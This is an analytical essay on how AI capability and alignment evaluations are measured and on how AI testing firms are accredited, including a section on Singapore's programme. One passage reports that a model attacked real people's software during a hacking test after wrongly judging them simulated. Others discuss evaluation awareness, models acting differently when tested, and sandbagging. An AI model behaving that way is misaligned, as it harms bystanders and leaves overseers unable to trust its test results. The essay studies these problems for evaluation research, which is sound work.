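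AISI's *More compute, more capability* applies the same idea to time horizons. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully 80 per cent of the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. (AISI has said its longest task takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation.) The larger budget also made progress over the past year look faster, with a trend about 60 per cent steeper, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones.

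More computing doesn't help on every benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. In the hacking tests, the agent also learned whether it had succeeded. This is realistic, since a hacker generally knows whether a break-in has worked, but someone trying to make a biological weapon may get no such feedback for weeks.

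### Two models and a misconfigured router

AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, shows how much the budget can matter. AISI spent five months building the simulated network with help from a security company. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. Each model started outside the network, without a password, and had to obtain a research department administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password).

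| | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Zorz (2026) also reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. At least half of its runs would have failed under the 50 million limit that AISI had called large in March, reducing the model's score from 100 per cent to 50 or less with the same weights and the same network. The table also shows that effort remains informative after a test has become too easy. The two Astra models have the same success rate, but the newer one needed less than half the time and money.

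The models solved a somewhat easier problem than the one AISI had designed, because the network's router was misconfigured. AISI had intended them to break into the outer computers first, but the error let them forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network and reach protected services directly. This affects the comparison between models less, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

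AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models' cyber safeguards were off. The network also had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows's security features because it didn't work well in the simulation. The models' success is still good evidence of a large advance since GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't show how likely they would be to break into a defended company.

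### When the model recognises the test

An AI test has the equivalent of commutability if the model behaves in it as it would in use. Test awareness can prevent this.

Anthropic has published rates of test awareness for its own models, based on alignment tests, which look for misconduct rather than skill. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines these rates in detail. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

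The model may have recognised a test in more than 43 per cent of transcripts, because awareness that affected nothing would score 5 or less. The figure also doesn't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. If a model misbehaved in 2 per cent of transcripts, and would also have misbehaved in all of the 43 per cent in which awareness shaped a choice, its rate without awareness could be as high as 45 per cent. If awareness only changed harmless details, the rate would still be 2 per cent. The rate without awareness is probably much closer to 2 per cent than to 45, but the published rates don't show how close.

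Some evidence about capability tests comes from July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5, during an AISI hacking test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

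A model that believes nobody is real may be more likely to attack, which would raise its score in a hacking test. Sandbagging would lower the score. An evaluator who detects test awareness therefore doesn't know whether to adjust the score up or down. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

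A model may be aware that it is being tested and never mention it, just as Houston's forensic analysts could suspect a planted case without reporting it. Reading the model's internal activity catches some of these cases. But a score of 1 on Anthropic's scale means only that the readouts showed no sign of awareness, and the tools may miss forms of it that nobody has looked for.

### A fixed procedure or the worst case

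Fuel laboratories made octane ratings comparable by fixing the engine and its operating conditions. AISI does something similar when it tracks the long-term trend in models' hacking skills. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable, although AISI acknowledges that this restricts what the models can do. The fixed limit is a sensible way to compare models from different years.

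A hazard assessment has a different purpose, because a criminal doesn't have to follow the procedure. Write $s(m, p)$ for the success rate of model $m$ under procedure $p$, and $p_0$ for the standard procedure. If $P$ is the set of all procedures that a determined user could try, the assessor wants to know

$$H(m) = \max_{p \in P} s(m, p) \geq s(m, p_0)$$

The standard score is a lower bound on the hazard, since the user could always copy the standard procedure and may find a better one. The set $P$ also grows as tokens become cheaper, programmers write better scaffolds, and people discover new prompts. $H(m)$ can therefore rise for years while the weights stay the same. The first Covid antibody standard went out of date in a similar way, because the virus changed after the plasma was stored. Nobody could guarantee that a certified value of $H(m)$ would hold for years, as a certificate for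 rice flour can.

Chemists also worry about incomplete extraction, but they can't miss more arsenic than the rice contains, and they can measure that total without extracting anything. AI evaluators can't measure a capability without eliciting it, so they can't tell how far below the maximum their results are.

This also changes what a disagreement means. If one laboratory finds 45 micrograms of lead and another finds 60, at least one result is wrong or the measurands differ. If one evaluator gets 45 per cent from a model and another gets 60, both can be valid lower bounds on its ability, and the higher one is more informative. This holds only if the test is sound, because leaked answers, a lenient judge or an open router can push a score above the model's real ability. Anyone who always takes the highest score will tend to pick up such errors.

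### Curves and dispositions

The strongest reply is to report a curve of performance against computing budget instead of a single score, and to describe the rest of the procedure in full, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. Two evaluators could then compare their results at any budget they had both covered. The lower end of the curve shows what a poorly funded attacker could do, and the upper end shows whether more money would still help. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, readers know that the last score is only a lower bound. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model reach harder tasks.

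This deals well with one kind of effort, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that the procedure itself can flatten a curve, for example when a time limit or poor handling of long conversations stops the agent from using its tokens well. They describe their methods as deliberately simple and their results as a lower bound. A curve for one scaffold doesn't show what a better scaffold would achieve, and AISI says that a better scaffold or human guidance could improve even the Zero Energy results.

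Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, offer a more fundamental reply. They argue that a capability is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. Nobody measures fragility by dropping glasses in assorted ways and averaging the breakages, or by searching for the cruellest way to drop one. An engineer varies the force and finds the point at which the glass breaks. Evaluators should likewise decide which features of a task make it difficult, measure those features independently, and vary them systematically. The result is a function:

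$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

Here $v$ is the behaviour (such as a successful attack), $\pi$ the features of the situation, and $\theta$ the properties of the model. For hacking, $\pi$ might include the number of steps in the attack and the novelty of the vulnerability. It can also include the available time and tools, which makes effort one of the variables rather than a source of unwanted variation.

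If this worked, two evaluators could use different tasks and still get comparable answers, as two engineers can measure breaking force with different machines. They could also estimate abilities that are too dangerous to test directly, by measuring the model on harmless tasks that share the relevant features and then extrapolating. Voudouris and colleagues compare this with estimating a material's strength without destroying it.

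AISI's time horizon is a rough attempt at such a scale, with difficulty measured by how long a task would take a person. It has some predictive value, since the tokens needed for a task rise roughly in proportion to that time. But AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test. Some of that must be chance, but if the rest is real, a single scale of difficulty leaves out something important. Voudouris and colleagues accept that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes tasks hard for AI models, and call this the central scientific challenge.

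Even a good theory would cover only the conditions someone had thought to vary. A new way of training or prompting a model could fall outside those conditions, so neither a curve nor a disposition guarantees an upper limit. Both give decision-makers a better basis for a forecast than a single score does, and the curve is available now.

### Archived weights as a check sample

An evaluator can still keep a frozen model to check its own work. The evaluator would store open weights with a checksum and the exact software that runs them. It would also have to fix the numerical precision, hardware type, conversation format, sampling settings, scaffold and tasks. The certified value would be an average score over many runs under those conditions, because individual runs would still vary.

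Model weights would in some respects make a better reference material than any chemical. Every copy is identical, a matching checksum shows that the file hasn't changed, and the supply can't run out as the antibody standard's did. The software needed to run the model is harder to preserve because old programs eventually stop working on new hardware.

Suppose several competent evaluators have established that the archived model scores 60 per cent on 100 fixed tasks, with a standard uncertainty of 1 point. Another evaluator makes five attempts at each task. Because the tasks are fixed, only the variation between attempts matters, and it contributes at most √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points. The expanded uncertainty of the difference is

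$$U_\Delta = 2\sqrt{2.2^2 + 1.0^2} \approx 4.8$$

The evaluator would notice any fault that lowered the archived model's score by more than about 5 points, slightly less than the drop caused by Singapore's faults in 2024. The check would also help with hosted models. If the hosted model's score changes but the archived model's does not, the evaluator can investigate the hosted model or its host before its own set-up.

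The check would be much less useful for judging whether the evaluator elicits enough from a new model. The two open-weight models in the 2025 joint exercise stopped improving before 1 million tokens. If either were the check sample, an evaluator that limited runs to 1 million tokens would get the certified score and conclude that its set-up was sound. The same limit would have stopped GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy at about a seventieth of its median run. The archived model would have the same weakness as a proficiency test on rice for laboratories that plan to analyse seaweed. The archived model may also be less likely than a newer model to recognise a test, in which case a normal result from it would not show that the newer model is behaving normally.

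An evaluator could reduce these problems by archiving a stronger open-weight model every few months and running it alongside the old one for a while. But the strongest closed models would still be more capable than anything in the archive. To cover those, a developer would have to preserve the exact version that evaluators tested and let them test it again after updating the public product.

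## Singapore's accreditation of AI testers: what competence must be shown

A company that hires an outside firm to test its chatbot can seldom check the firm's work. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article on the AI testing industry, Shea Brown of the assurance firm BABL AI says that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Singapore has begun accrediting AI testing firms to help clients choose.

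Singapore's digital minister announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs it. Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026) describes the programme as reportedly the first in Asia. The foundation launched it on 14 October and named five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

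### Who can apply, and for what

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* requires applicants to sell technical testing of generative AI applications as a service, so a company that only sells testing software does not qualify. Applying is free. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply for renewal.

The foundation assesses a firm's technical competence, good standing, finances, operational readiness, and ability to do the work it advertises. Good standing includes a relevant track record and a commitment to doing business in Singapore. Most of these criteria would help a client avoid a firm that might fail partway through a contract, but only technical competence bears directly on whether the firm's test results are correct.

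Each accreditation covers specific services, as laboratory accreditation does. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said at the launch that accreditation does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

The AI Verify Foundation judges a firm's technical competence by comparing the services it claims to offer with guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit for applications built on language models. The foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the risks covered by the kit's core benchmarks: made-up or inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. These are sensible things to check in a bank's chatbot, but skill at checking them is weak evidence that a firm could measure how well a new model breaks into computer networks, because that measurement requires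 different tasks and far more elicitation.

### Documents and past work

A firm that wants accreditation first has a short conversation with the foundation or fills in a questionnaire, then submits an application with supporting materials for review. The foundation's published descriptions don't mention a common system with known faults that every applicant must test. A reviewer may well ask a firm to demonstrate its methods, but unless all firms test the same system, nobody can tell whether they would reach the same result.

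The firms' track records don't supply that comparison either. Several of them had worked in the foundation's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which pairs companies that use AI with independent testers. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) describes its latest 13 cases, nine of which involved firms that the foundation later accredited:

| Firm | Applications tested in the latest group |
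|---|---|
| AIDX Tech | Job matching; an emotional-support chatbot for young people; a product with emotionally responsive features |
| Knovel Engineering | An accounting app; a voicebot for training medical students; a management chatbot |
| Vulcan | A multilingual internal chatbot; a retail chatbot |
| Resaro | A legal question-answering tool |
| PwC Singapore | None listed |

Only one firm tested each application, so if AIDX had missed a serious fault in the emotional-support chatbot, no second result would have revealed it. The client might never have found out unless something went wrong. A long list of past clients is therefore better evidence that a firm delivers reports on time than that its reports are correct.

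*Testing the testers*, from Compare the Cloud, reports on a similar accreditation from CREST, an international cybersecurity non-profit, for firms that test the security of generative AI. CREST assesses a firm's expertise, methods, tools and quality controls, among other things. These criteria also concern how the firm works, not how its results compare with anyone else's.

### What a laboratory would have to do

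ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to take part in comparisons with other laboratories where they are available. The laboratory must also plan and review this monitoring, according to Canada's accreditation body (SCC, 2024). Accreditors can use the results in their assessments, because the standard that governs their work includes reviewing proficiency-test performance as an assessment technique (ILAC, 2024).

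The Singapore programme is not obviously more lenient on proficiency testing than the wording of ISO/IEC 17025. No proficiency test for AI testers seems to be available, so an AI testing firm could hardly breach the standard's clause on proficiency testing by failing to take one. But some accreditors expect more. TTBS's *EQA Requirements* (2024), published by the standards bureau of Trinidad and Tobago, expects a laboratory without access to a suitable proficiency scheme to take part in some other interlaboratory comparison. Five accredited firms are enough for such a comparison. They could all test the same chatbot, much as laboratories test portions of one patient's specimen, and read one another's transcripts wherever their results differed.

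### ISO/IEC 42119-8

Comparisons would be easier if the firms followed a common written method. Singapore is promoting one, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red teaming (improvising prompts to find a system's weaknesses).

In April 2026 IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) presented ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 as the first international standard of its kind for generative AI, and said that it would make results more reproducible and comparable. Voting on the proposal had closed in June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a notice from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. Work began in September 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*. In mid-2026 ISO still listed the project at stage 20.00, with a working group's draft prepared; publication is stage 60. The document will be a technical specification, which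 ISO uses for subjects that are still developing, and not a full international standard.

The proposal, reproduced in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, covers systems that take text prompts and reply in text. It would standardise definitions, the approach to testing, the analysis of results and the documentation. Its red teaming is limited to attacks made through prompts, so it leaves out techniques such as poisoning a model's training data. Agents that act through tools, which cause many of the hardest problems in hazard evaluation, do not fit its scope well. (A companion document, part 7 of the same series, is meant to cover red teaming for any kind of AI system.)

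The proposal also says that the standard will be qualitative and will not set figures such as a minimum number of prompts. Suppose one firm tries 50 hostile prompts and another tries 1,000, and neither gets a harmful reply. If the prompts are a random sample of what attackers would try, the 95 per cent upper limits on the true failure rate are

$$1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%$$

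Both firms could follow the standard and report finding no failures, although the first has ruled out very little. A standard that only lists what a tester must consider will make reports easier to read side by side, but it won't make their scores comparable in the way that the fixed procedure for octane ratings does.

It makes sense to leave the figures out, because a chatbot for lawyers and one for children need different tests, and any number fixed now might soon be outdated. NIST made a similar choice when it planned a draft standard on AI testing. Its *Outline* puts specific methods in an appendix because they are so diverse and, in some cases, immature.

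### The demand for outside assessors

Developers of the most capable models will soon need many more outside assessors. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois has become the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. This requirement does not by itself ensure that anyone checks the auditor's measurements. An auditor could, for example, check whether a company followed its own safety policy without rerunning any of the company's tests. If the auditor did run tests, someone would still have to find out whether another auditor would get the same results.

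Six US companies are due to move much sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know those standards. None of these steps involves comparing the auditors' technical results.

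*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for overseeing auditors. It proposes that auditors see non-public information, such as training processes and governance records, and rate the assurance each audit gives on a four-level scale. The first level matches the best current practice. The top two, which would require auditors to rely far less on the company's word, are not yet feasible.

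Three of their eight recommendations concern the quality of the auditors:

- Companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers should pay for independent analysis of audits and auditors, and publish the findings.
- Policymakers should create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of US listed companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.
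- The field should set up an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities.

This goes well beyond the Singapore programme, because reviewers would examine finished audits as well as applications. It could also reveal wrong results if the reviewers repeated some of the tests. But a reviewer who reads only the file will miss faults that look normal on paper, such as a token limit that is slightly too low. None of the eight recommendations is for a proficiency test, though the "auditor of auditors" would be well placed to require one.

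### Who could run a scheme for dangerous capabilities

A proficiency scheme for chatbot testers would be fairly easy to organise, since a chatbot with planted faults endangers nobody. Dangerous capabilities are harder, partly because so few organisations measure them. Only six members of the international network of AI institutes ran any models in its third joint exercise. ISO 13528 estimates the uncertainty of a consensus among $p$ participants as

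$$u(x_{pt}) = \frac{1.25\, s^*}{\sqrt{p}}$$

where $s^*$ is the robust spread of their results. If that spread equals the allowance $\sigma_{pt}$, six participants give an uncertainty of 0.51 $\sigma_{pt}$, well above the usual limit of 0.3. Getting below the limit would take 18 participants. The organiser of a small scheme therefore needs a value from elsewhere, such as the known score of a model with a suppressed skill. Random code numbers would also be poor protection for the participants' identities, because in a group of six people could often guess who was who.

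Secrecy is another obstacle. The organiser could send every evaluator the same tasks, but tasks about biological weapons may be too dangerous to circulate, and leaked tasks are useless for the next round. It could let each evaluator test a common model with its own secret tasks, but then the percentages would not be comparable, and the organiser could score only broad conclusions, such as whether the evaluator noticed a hidden skill. Or it could run the tasks on its own computers and let evaluators connect their scaffolds. That would test elicitation fairly well, provided the evaluators' staff were cleared to read the transcripts, which they would need to find their own mistakes.

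Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant deeper access to their models through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. A proficiency testing scheme that used a closed model would need the developer's consent for every round. An open-weight model would avoid this, but evaluators would be tested on a weaker model than the ones they are most worried about.

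The candidates to run such a scheme all have some conflict of interest. A developer has the best models and could plant a skill in one, but it would be grading organisations that judge its own products. A government institute such as the UK's has the expertise and the secret tasks, but it is also one of the few possible participants and could not fairly take its own test. The AI Verify Foundation knows the testing firms well but may be too close to them. Its premier members include Google, Microsoft and Resaro, which contributed testing algorithms to the foundation's toolkit and was one of the first five firms it accredited. There is no evidence that these ties affected the accreditation decision, and a young industry can hardly write guidelines without the firms that do the work. The conflict would be more serious if the foundation had to publish a failing score for one of its members.

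A separate provider looks like the best option. ISO/IEC 17043 would let it pay a government institute or a research group to prepare the models. The Singapore Accreditation Council (SAC) could accredit it, having run a scheme for such providers since 2013, according to SAC's *Proficiency Testing Providers*. The council's current rules, *PTP 001* (2026), require providers to withhold participants' results from staff who may have a conflict of interest. That rule could exclude a large share of the qualified people in this field. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, tells Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is currently "nearly impossible". The provider would also need money from someone other than the participants and the developers, at least at first, because six fees would not cover making new models for every round.

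### Whether to accredit now or wait

The main argument for starting now is that companies will hire testers anyway. Fathom reports that without accreditation they rely on reputation and personal contacts, which favours well-known firms over competent ones. A basic review can at least exclude firms that have never done the work. Singapore's scheme is also cautious, in that the foundation states that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. Accreditation lasts one year, which gives the foundation regular chances to raise its requirements.

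The argument for waiting is that a certificate may give a firm's results more authority than its methods deserve. Brown would build accreditation before anything else, but also says that no hard standards define sufficient testing. Chowdhury has to work out with every client what a good result would be, and Fathom concludes that no two firms' results can be compared. Britain's government has also considered accreditation. The accountants' institute ICAEW, in its summary *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, gives accreditation's dependence on global technical standards as the main drawback. A client who sees "accredited" may not read the page that explains the certificate's limits, and a regulator in a hurry might accept the same certificate for work on dangerous capabilities that the foundation never assessed.

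The history of HbA1c suggests that a field need not wait for mature methods if its laboratories compare their results on shared samples. Accreditation based on documents doesn't include such comparisons, but the foundation could add them cheaply. The first five accreditations come up for renewal around October 2027, before the first Illinois audits. By then, the foundation could ask each firm to test the same application with, say, 20 planted faults, and a clean version to check for false alarms. A firm that found 15 of the 20 would have a detection rate between 51 and 91 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The test would therefore identify a bad firm, although the range is too wide to rank good ones.
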